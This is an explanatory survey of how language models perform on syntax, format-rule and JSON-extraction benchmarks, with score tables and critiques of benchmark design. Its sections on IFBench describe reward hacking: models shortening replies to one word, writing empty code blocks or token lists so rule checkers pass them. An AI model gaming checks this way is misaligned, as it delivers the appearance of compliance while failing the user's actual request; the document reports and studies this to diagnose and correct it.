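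These details could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to change its direction. The comparison spans two developers and more than two years of progress, so it can't show that Anthropic's models write better Dafny syntax than OpenAI's current ones. Syntax also wasn't the main remaining difficulty for Claude Opus 4.5. On its first attempt, it produced annotations that the verifier accepted for only 46.4% of the programs, although verifier feedback raised this to 96.4% within ten attempts.

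### TLA+, a rare language

Engineers use TLA+ to describe systems in which many things happen at once, such as distributed databases. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) estimate that only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public. They gave 25 open models descriptions of 26 specifications, with three worked examples, and only 26.6% of the outputs parsed. Results varied widely by model, with Qwen3-30B writing 23 specifications that parsed and CodeLlama writing 3.

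Five proprietary models did much better on the same test. GPT-5's output parsed for all 26 specifications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 24, Claude Opus 4.1's for 23, Claude Haiku 4.5's for 21 and GPT-4o's for 20. With so few specifications, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

Some of the open models' mistakes appeared in every model family. In TLA+, "x is in S and y is positive" is written `x \in S /\ y > 0`. Models often wrote `x ∈ S ∧ y > 0` instead, the notation used in mathematics books, and the parser rejected it. Other mistakes were much more common in particular models. QwQ, a reasoning model, put semicolons in 35% of its files, although TLA+ has none. When completing partly written specifications, it left blocks of its reasoning in every file. DeepSeek-R1 7B left backticks, which mark code in formatted text, in 12 of 26 files. A script could remove all of these errors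 without changing the model.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test, asked three frontier models for 100 specifications, then ran a parser and a model checker, a program that explores every state the described system can reach. A common failure was a specification that parsed but used different names from those in the checker's configuration file, which the language models could not see.

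| Model | Parses | Passes the model checker | Share of failures at the parser | Share of failures from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 41% | 47% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly had more trouble with syntax than the other two, although it ran with different sampling settings. Parse errors were even more dominant for the three open models tested, since only 7% to 29% of their outputs parsed.

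At least two of the three frontier models had the same outcome on 85 of the 100 specifications. *TLA+-Bench* interprets this as evidence that failure depends on the specification as much as on the model. But name mismatches were so common that, given the rates in the table, at least two models would agree on roughly 75 to 78 specifications even if outcomes were independent. Stronger evidence is that all three models had name mismatches on the same 29 specifications, compared with about 18 expected under independence. Some specifications are difficult for every model, but the figure of 85 exaggerates the effect.

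Parse errors also depend on the task. In SysMoBench, another TLA+ test, models write a specification of a real system from its source code. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), frontier models score near 100% on syntax in this test, but their specifications match the real system's behaviour only about 46% of the time.

### Does familiarity explain the differences?

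Familiarity with a language seems to matter a great deal, at least when very common languages are compared with very rare ones. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) tested older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. No model produced a compile error in Python or JavaScript, while Go, C++ and Java caused more trouble. Whitespace, in which models rarely wrote valid code, is far less common than any of these. Sharma and Chopra counted 125 public GitHub repositories tagged Whitespace and 684,596 tagged Python.

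But languages also differ in how much their validators reject. A Java compiler catches many type errors before anything runs, whereas Python will start a program that adds a number to a piece of text and fail only when it reaches that line. Python programs therefore produce few compile errors partly because Python checks less. Rare languages differ in the same way. Befunge-98, in which instructions sit on a two-dimensional grid, had only 86 repositories, fewer than Whitespace, yet compile errors made up only 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's results in it. Befunge-98 accepts almost any arrangement of characters, while a single visible character in the wrong place can spoil a Whitespace program.

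Familiarity with other languages can also cause errors. The mathematical symbols and semicolons that models put in TLA+ appear to come from more familiar notations. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues attribute the poor results of models specialised in code to this interference. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine training data, and specialised models such as CodeLlama were also older than the best general models in the test.

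Differences between models are harder to explain by exposure to a language in training. Every developer has access to the same public TLA+, yet parse rates in *TLA+-Bench* ranged from 7% to 89%. Some developers may have collected more of it or generated their own examples, but outsiders can't check. The three Qwen2.5 models are a closer comparison because they come from one developer and one generation and probably learned from similar data. In MLIR, the filters for the 14-billion-parameter model caught 84.8% of that model's errors but only 11.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model often invented operators, while the larger one more often gave real operators the wrong number of arguments. If their training data was as similar as it seems, exposure to MLIR can't explain that difference.

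## Format rules in documents and conversations

Frontier models break simple rules about ordinary text, such as those for headings, tables and word counts. Too little training data may explain why a model writes bad TLA+, but it can't explain these failures, because the documents models learn from are full of these features. How often models break the rules depends on how many apply at once and how much of the text each one covers.

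### Rules for a section and rules for the whole text

AI21 Labs released LIFT-Bench in October 2026 with the paper *LIFT*. Each of its 784 tasks asks for a document on a given topic. In 604 of them, the prompt contains an outline and lists separate rules under its headings. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for instance, the section on history has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The scoring software checks these rules against that section alone. The other 180 tasks have no outline, and every rule applies to the whole reply.

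Programs check five kinds of rule: whether the headings match the outline, which language the text is in, which letter case it uses, how many emojis it has and how often a keyword appears. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges the other four kinds, which concern content, tables, lists and code. It was more lenient than human annotators in a comparison on 305 items, accepting 45 of the 78 items that the humans rejected and rejecting 6 of the 227 that they accepted.

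Each model wrote every document eight times. The score combines program-checked and judged rules. It is roughly the average share of rules met, so it is much closer to a constraint-level pass rate than to a task-level one.

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
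| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 scores highest on section rules, where it beats the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 37 points, but the two models tie on whole-text rules. The scores of two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fall far less than GPT-5.5's between section rules and whole-text rules. The margins of error are 0.01 to 0.03 for section rules and 0.03 or 0.04 for whole-text rules.

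The number of rules doesn't explain the drop. A whole-text task has at most 10 rules, while a document with an outline can have up to 80. When the researchers compared only tasks with 10 rules or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 did significantly worse with whole-text rules. GPT-5 nano therefore probably averaged higher on whole-text tasks because those tasks have fewer rules.

Whole-text rules are harder partly because a slip anywhere breaks them. If the entire reply must be in capitals, one lower-case line fails the rule, whereas in a document with an outline the same slip affects only one section. Models that write long replies have more chances to slip. Some rules may also conflict, since the software that generated the tasks did not check whether a task's rules were compatible. But such conflicts would lower every model's score, so they don't explain why Kimi K3 scores 13 points higher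 than GPT-5.5.

The best clue to the cause is the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which according to *LIFT* share a base model and differ only in post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model how to respond. They score the same with section rules, but GLM-5.3 scores 18 points lower with whole-text rules. Post-training can evidently make a model worse at following one kind of format rule without affecting another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also score lower than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on both measures, though by smaller amounts, so newer versions don't always follow format rules better.

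### Which rules separate the models

Frontier models came close to a perfect score on headings, emoji counts and content. They differed more on letter case, lists, tables and code. On code, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.83. However, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average than Kimi K3 over all section rules. Among the weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell behind mainly on lists and tables, and GPT-5 nano on tables and letter case.

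The code result is hard to interpret because no program runs or parses the code. A typical rule asks for Python code that computes reaction rates from an equation. The scoring software extracts one code block from the section, and the judge decides whether it does what the rule asks. A low score could mean that the code was wrong or missing, or that the model put another block before it. Kimi K3 clearly satisfied this judge more often, but that doesn't show that it makes fewer syntax errors.

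GPT 5.2 High and Gemini 3.0 Pro also differed on tables in *IF Benchmark*, a small comparison by the data company Deccan AI. Three people scored each reply to 278 prompts. GPT fully followed the constraints in 70.9% of its replies and Gemini in 59.4%, but GPT broke the required table format in 42.6% of cases and Gemini in 10.6%. These percentages fit 20 and 5 bad tables out of 47, a gap much larger than chance would likely produce. For structured data, GPT's failure rate of 17.6% and Gemini's of 7.8% fit 9 and 4 failures out of 51, a difference that could be chance.

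GPT was better at word counts and worse at sentence counts. The model that lost overall was better at tables. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because people did the scoring and Deccan AI gives two different success rates for Gemini on the same group of prompts, 78.6% and 67.3%.

### Several rules in one conversation

People often add rules during a conversation, such as asking for a poem, then a shorter version, then a pattern in the sentences. Xu and colleagues modelled this in the program-checked half of ComplexIF, which has 1,245 conversations with 4 to 10 user messages each. The first message contains one rule, and later messages may add one or two more. The model receives the whole conversation, including earlier replies that another model wrote in advance, and writes only the final reply.

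The table gives the task-level pass rates, in percent, for 11 of the 14 models. The other three are further versions of Qwen3.5.

| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 27.5 |
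| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 |

The 14 models averaged 25.1%. Most failed more often than not even with a single rule, because these rules require far more exact control than those in IFEval. One requires a keyword at an exact position in a sentence, and another requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the alphabet story right in four of the 31 tasks that included it and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two, while the 12 models from other families failed in all 369 attempts.

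With three rules instead of one, most models' pass rates fall to about a third of what they were, whether they started at 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models' rates fall to about half. The average share of individual rules met stays between 33% and 40%, so the drop comes mainly from having to meet all the rules at once.

The length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Each extra user message changed the pass rate by +0.53 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.46. Models also obeyed a rule from the opening message about as often as one from just before the final reply. The design can't fully separate the effect of conversation length from that of the rule's age, since the first rule always appears in the first message and is therefore as old as the conversation. Ten messages is also fairly short, and Xu and colleagues point to another test, with 50-turn conversations, in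 which accuracy did fall.

The ranking puts most open models at a disadvantage because the Claude and Gemini models reasoned before they answered, while the Qwen and Gemma models did not and GPT-OSS 120B ran at medium effort. In a separate experiment, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, above the 31.5% of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. Reasoning also increased the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per reply to more than 5,000.

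A smaller bias works against the closed models. The test counts empty replies as failures, and 246 of the 249 empty replies came from the Claude and Gemini models. These made up 4% of those models' replies, and some were empty because the provider's filter had blocked the prompt.

### How the choice of tasks affects the ranking

To ensure that every task was solvable, Xu and colleagues had a strong model, the generator, play out each conversation and write up to eight final replies. They kept a task only if at least one reply obeyed every rule. GPT-5.4 was the generator for 1,010 of the final tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for 235.

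This biases the test towards the generators. Gemini gets no credit for obeying a combination of rules that GPT-5.4 can't, because the task is dropped, but it still fails any task that GPT-5.4 can do and it can't. GPT-5.4 would have the largest advantage, but the results don't show this because it isn't among the 14 models. If it were added later, its score would probably be inflated.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated some of the tasks it was ranked on, but this probably gave it only a small advantage. It generated only 19% of the tasks, and those were easier for almost every model, by up to 12 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not have this advantage and still finished 17 points ahead of Claude, so its first place among these 14 models looks solid.

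The filter may also hide some of the damage that extra rules do. A task with one hard rule has a fair chance of passing the filter because the generator gets eight attempts, but a task with three hard rules rarely passes. The three-rule tasks in the final set may therefore contain easier rules than the one-rule tasks, which could be why the share of individual rules met doesn't fall.

The other half of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with instructions about qualities such as tone or persona, which mostly need a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on these tasks with 76.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of the tasks and their lists of requirements, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved. It was also one of the three judges. Its lead over Gemini is 6.0 points when it is the judge, 3.2 when GPT-OSS 120B is, and 1.6 when GPT-5.5 is, which is within the noise.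 Because of these advantages, its lead is weak evidence about which model is better at following such instructions.

### From one rule to twelve

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, and programs checked every rule. The 36 kinds of rule include avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and using no word twice. Software combined them at random and discarded combinations that no text could satisfy, without asking whether a model had managed them. The average share of single rules met, for a task with *k* rules, closely follows the formula

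share = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

so each extra rule multiplies the share by 0.922. It starts at 72% with one rule and reaches about 41% with eight. The share of tasks in which a model obeyed all eight rules was only 5.7%.

Models met all eight rules much more often than they would if every model met every rule 41% of the time and misses were independent. In that case, all eight would hold in fewer than one task in a thousand. The difference is largely due to how much models and rules vary. A strong model given easy rules often meets all eight, while a weak model given hard ones almost never does. For a given model, failures on different rules were nearly unrelated, except where both rules depended on the same feature. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

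Unlike ComplexIF, this test shows that success rates for individual rules fall as more rules are added. Models produced the exact number of paragraphs required every time when that was the only rule, but only 40% of the time on average across all tasks that included it. Their success rate at avoiding a given word fell only from 98% to 90%. Success rates fell about twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about vocabulary, presumably because a model can rule out a word once but has to keep counting paragraphs until the end.

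The next table shows nine of the 15 models. The last column gives the smallest number of rules at which a model obeyed every rule in fewer than half of its tasks.

| Model | Tasks with all rules met | Single rules met | Under half from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 4 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 55.6% | 3 rules |
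| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% | 35.6% | 3 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 rules |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 34.0% | 2 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 15.5% | 1 rule |

Llama 3.1 405B met more individual rules than Gemini 3.1 Pro but completed less than a third as many tasks, because its misses were spread over most of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rates for individual rules and whole tasks are close, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's are equal, which suggests that these two models often failed every rule in a task at once.

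Cut-off replies could cause this pattern, because a model that reasons at length may reach its output limit before it finishes the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five rules instead of three. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable tasks were refusals, compared with fewer than 1% of Llama's. The table therefore reflects output limits and refusals as well as the ability to follow formal constraints, and the order below the first few places means little.

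In LIFT-Bench, adding section rules lowers strong models' scores much less than weak models' scores. From the lightest to the heaviest load in short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 to 0.93, Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.94 to 0.82, and GPT-5 nano's from 0.71 to 0.47. When a section kept the same number of rules while the rest of the document gained more, each step up in load lowered GPT-5 nano's score on that section by 5.5%, and Kimi K3's and Claude Opus 4.8's by only 0.4%. Small models seem to get worse at following a section's rules when the prompt contains many others. For a long document with many rules, it probably helps to tie each rule to a section wherever possible.

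Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan first had no consistent effect. Having a model check and revise its answer helped one model noticeably and the others little or not at all. Taking the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more rules, but the gain was only about two-fifths of what five independent attempts should bring, because models tended to fail the same tasks each time. Retrying will therefore recover fewer failures than the single-attempt pass rate suggests.

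### IFBench and training on the checker

ComplexIF takes its program-checked rules from IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' successor to IFEval. IFBench has 300 prompts, each of which adds one or two of these rules to a single request, often one that a real user sent to a chatbot. The best IFBench scores have risen quickly from under 50% in 2025, but in August 2026 some of the strongest systems still met far fewer rules when several applied at once.

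In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each, and no Claude, GPT or Gemini model was in the top three. The firm uses 294 of the benchmark's prompts, according to LabIndex, a reference site on benchmarks, so each prompt is worth 0.34 points and the top three are effectively tied.

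Developers can train for this kind of test directly. Alongside IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues published IFTrain, a training set with different rules but the same kind of checker. During training, a model writes several replies to a prompt, the checker scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest version, the score does not depend on whether the reply answers the request, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a general score for quality.

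LIFT-Bench tried the simple version on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It also trained a copy of the model on its own training set, LIFT-Train, in which most of the score depends on content.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |

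Each training set mainly improved scores on the test it resembles. Training on IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench but under 3 on LIFT-Bench, while training on LIFT-Train added 40 points on LIFT-Bench but under 1 on IFBench. Obeying formal rules therefore seems to involve many fairly separate skills, at least in a model of this size. If the same is true of frontier models, the rules each developer chooses to train on could explain much of why rankings change from test to test.

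The model trained on IFTrain also learned to pass the checks by shortening its replies. Their median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 of training, and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911 and 1912, with no word used more than four times. The model replied "China", and the checker gave it full marks. The model's score fell slightly on AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written criteria that also cover content. The median reply from the model trained on LIFT-Train stayed between 389 and 534 words.

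This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the score in a way that defeats its purpose. LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in topics and layout as well as scoring, so the researchers also trained on a version closer to IFTrain's style, with whole-text rules in plain prompts. That version did not cause the collapse in length either, which supports the view that scoring the content prevented it.

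### High scores and poor answers

Frontier models take similar shortcuts. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran several of them on IFBench with and without the extra rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When a rule required the reply to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this reply 2.00, but the checker counted it as a success.

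Models that met more rules tended to give worse answers, and those with the highest rule scores lost the most quality when the rules were added. Some loss is unavoidable, because the judges rated depth and helpfulness, and a reply that isn't allowed to repeat words can't explain much. But a limit of five numbers still allows a full explanation, so the rule didn't force DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply, which was simply the easiest way to pass.

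Vasileva found the same pattern in a test with no judge. One rule required code blocks, and 82.4% of the replies that passed it contained only a block's opening and closing marks, with no code between them. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. A stricter checker would catch an empty block, but one that recognises a poor explanation is much harder to write.

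These results weaken any ranking based on checkers alone, including Artificial Analysis's ranking and the program-checked half of ComplexIF, which uses 54 of IFBench's 58 rule types. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeys these rules more often than the other 13 models, but the scores don't show how good its answers were. This problem affects LIFT-Bench less because it also scores content, although its lenient judge will pass some poor answers.

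Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the rules and *y* a reply. The probability of a reply that suits both the request and the rules is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The first factor is high if the reply obeys the rules, and a checker estimates this factor well. The second is the probability of the reply given the request alone, which is low for a reply like "China". The denominator is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Training on the checker alone rewards only the first factor.

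Yoon and colleagues tried the obvious repair on Qwen3-1.7B, adding a bonus for replies to which the original model assigns a high probability given the request. Qwen3-1.7B then began to repeat itself, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF, therefore sets limits in both directions. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the rules and once without, and the software computes how likely each answer is, per token, given the request alone. These two values are the lower and upper limits. During training, a reply's reward depends on where its own likelihood falls:

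- Below the lower limit, the reply gets only the checker's score.
- Between the limits, it also gets a bonus of 0.1, provided it met at least one rule.
- Above the upper limit, it gets nothing, which removes the incentive to repeat phrases.

Yoon and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three small open models. They used two of the models both with and without reasoning, so the figures are averages over five set-ups.

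| Training | IFBench prompts passed | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost more than half of the gain in obedience. It also did better than checker-only training in 41 of 45 comparisons on three broader tests. The exceptions were all on output format and length, where checker-only training did better in four of the five set-ups. Training on the checker alone still works best for a developer who cares only about form.

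## Extracting data into a fixed JSON schema

Companies use language models to turn invoices, medical records and meeting notes into database entries. The output has to fit a JSON schema and contain the right values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on both requirements in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They work for JigsawStack, which makes Interfaze, one of the models tested.

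Each record in the benchmark consists of a source text, a question, a JSON schema and a reference answer. The sources are Wikipedia passages for 5,000 records, PDF documents for 209 and recorded meetings for 115. Models receive the documents and meetings as text, so the scores don't depend on how well they process images or audio. Most schemas contain lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting.

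In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt, and nothing enforced it. Models could write up to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning was switched off wherever the developer allowed it.

### One record and its scores

A simplified record from the paper has this reference answer:

```
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American", "is_alive": false}
```

Suppose a model returns this instead:

```
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "United States", "is_alive": false}
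```

The output is valid JSON, fits the schema and has the right types, so it gets full marks for form. Two of the three values match the reference exactly, so the value score is 66.7% and the record does not count as fully correct.

"United States" is arguably a different wording, not an error. A model made a clearer mistake on a transcript of a product meeting, returning the target market as "25 to 35" when it was "15 to 35 years". No schema check can catch this, because both are ordinary strings.

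Another measure gives partial credit for shared words. It divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both values. The wrong age range shares "to" and "35" with the reference, so it scores 2 × 2/(4 + 3), or 0.57. "United States" shares no words with "American" and scores 0. Neither measure reliably distinguishes a wrong fact from a different wording.

If an output doesn't parse or breaks the schema, all its value scores are zero. On the Wikipedia records, a valid output also gets zero if its set of fields differs too much from the reference's. The full version of the Hal Ashby record compares two directors and has six values. An output that lists only one director fits the schema but has four of the six values, which is too few, so even its correct values score zero.

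### Valid JSON and correct values

The paper's 21 models don't include several newer ones, but Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* now covers 29, and this table shows a selection. The averages give harder schemas more weight, and the Wikipedia records account for about 93% of the total weight. The last column is the second divided by the first, which works because invalid outputs score zero on values.

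| Model | Valid JSON | Correct values | With partial credit | Fully correct records | Correct values in valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 54.2% | 84.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97.5% | 80.6% | 87.2% | 49.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 96.9% | 80.1% | 86.3% | 50.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 46.9% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 49.0% | 82.9% |
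| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 49.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 46.4% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 86.8% | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3% | 78.7% | 87.7% | 42.4% | 79.3% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 80.7% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 36.2% | 78.9% |

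"Valid JSON" here means the output parses and fits the schema. The leaderboard also scores type correctness, but each model's type score is practically the same as its valid JSON score, since a wrong type already breaks the schema.

GPT-5.4 writes valid JSON more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini gets more values right, and its share of fully correct records is 7.3 percentage points higher. With more than 5,000 records, chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. A validator would reject about 34 of every 1,000 Gemini outputs and 7 of every 1,000 from GPT-5.4, and a developer's software could retry those. Many more outputs pass the validator but contain at least one value that differs from the reference, roughly 420 per 1,000 for Gemini and 520 for GPT-5.4.

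Gemini had one advantage over GPT-5.4, which ran without reasoning. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* points out that Gemini's reasoning can't be fully switched off. But that reasoning may have lowered Gemini's validity score, if it used up part of the 2,048-token limit and left some documents unfinished.

GPT-OSS-20B comes last mainly because it produces invalid JSON. On the Wikipedia records, 659 of its 5,000 outputs did not parse. Its valid outputs are about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4.7, so constrained decoding could probably recover much of the difference. Schematron-8B's JSON is almost perfectly formed, but many of its values are wrong. The last column may somewhat overstate the accuracy of models that often fail, because their valid outputs could come from easier records.

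Claude Opus 4.7 scores highest of all 29 models when partial credit is given, but it gets fewer records fully correct than the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. It probably often gives the right content in different words. The reference for the Hal Ashby record, which Singh and colleagues print in full, includes the free-text explanation "Hal Ashby was American, Ciro Ippolito is Italian." A model that gets every fact right but words this explanation differently scores 5/6 (83%), and the record doesn't count as fully correct.

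Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference answers for the Wikipedia records, and human reviewers then accepted or edited them, so Gemini models may match the reference wording more often. This can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B have about as many fully correct records as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 doubtful, because the two are tied when partial credit is given.

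Interfaze also notes that GPT-5.5 scores no higher than GPT-5.4 on values, and concludes that more computing power hasn't solved the problem. If much of the remaining loss comes from wording, better models would have little room to improve on this test. Interfaze's own model did rise from 79.5% to 80.5% on values between the launch post and the current leaderboard, while the other models' scores stayed the same.

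### Documents and meetings

On the PDF documents, Gemma 4 31B led the paper's 21 models with 67.2% of values correct, followed by GLM-4.7 with 57.5%. Gemma's output was valid for 99.5% of these records, but GLM-4.7's was valid for only 84.9%. Among valid outputs, their accuracy was nearly identical, at 67.5% and 67.7%. Invalid output therefore lowered GLM-4.7's score on these documents by about ten points, although Singh and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that following the schema is not the bottleneck.

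The models' ranking on valid JSON also changes with the source. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.9% of Wikipedia passages, 92.0% of documents and 86.9% of meetings. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, reached 99.1% on meetings. It got 114 of 115 records right to GPT-5.4's 100, a difference too large to be chance. The test doesn't show why, but one possibility is that longer answers ran into the token limit.

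Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score for correct values on meetings, at only 23.7%. The transcripts average more than 7,000 tokens, and the models do miss facts in them, but the questions are also open-ended. For example, the reference answer to a question about key technical decisions and assigned tasks includes the task "Write baseline for prototype", and few models would choose exactly those words. With partial credit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4%, so the lower figure is a poor measure of how often its facts were wrong.

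### Errors in the reference answers

Reference answers can also be wrong. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that many apparent model errors on public extraction test sets were mistakes in the reference answers. Every set they examined had many wrong or inconsistent answers. In a set of financial texts, for example, annotators extracted one kind of detail from some records but not from equivalent ones. Goh and Mueller show examples from three of the sets but give no error rates, and their company, Cleanlab, profits from such findings because it sells software for finding errors in data.

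The effect of errors in the reference answers on a comparison depends on whether they favour one model. If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong and no model reproduces the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *a*(1 − *e*). With 3% errors, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.94, which hardly matters. But if one model reproduces half of the wrong answers, perhaps because a related model wrote the drafts, it gains 1.5 points that its competitors don't get. With 20% errors, it would gain 10 points.

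Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their Wikipedia records still contained errors after review. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced all of these errors, it would gain at most about 3 points on fully correct records, less than half its lead over GPT-5.4. Differences in wording are a more serious problem for ranking Gemini 3.1 Pro above GPT-5.4. The many models that got between 79% and 81% of values correct are too close to rank.

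Goh and Mueller also published four sets with cleaner references and tested five models from OpenAI and Google on them. The table gives the share of outputs in which each of the two strongest models got every field correct.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Describing data tables | 76% | 77% |
| Insurance claims | 30% | 30% |
| Names, dates and amounts in financial texts | 70.0% | 62.4% |
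| Personal information | 46% | 44% |

Only the financial texts show a sizeable gap between models. On insurance claims, the five models scored 30%, 33.3% or 40%. These scores are consistent with a set of just 30 documents, where each document would change a score by 3.3 points.

### What the developers enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer to enforce a developer's schema, but support only part of the JSON Schema standard. The details come from the companies' current documentation (OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs*). In the table, a recursive schema is one that refers to itself, such as one for an employee record that contains a list of other employee records.

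| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
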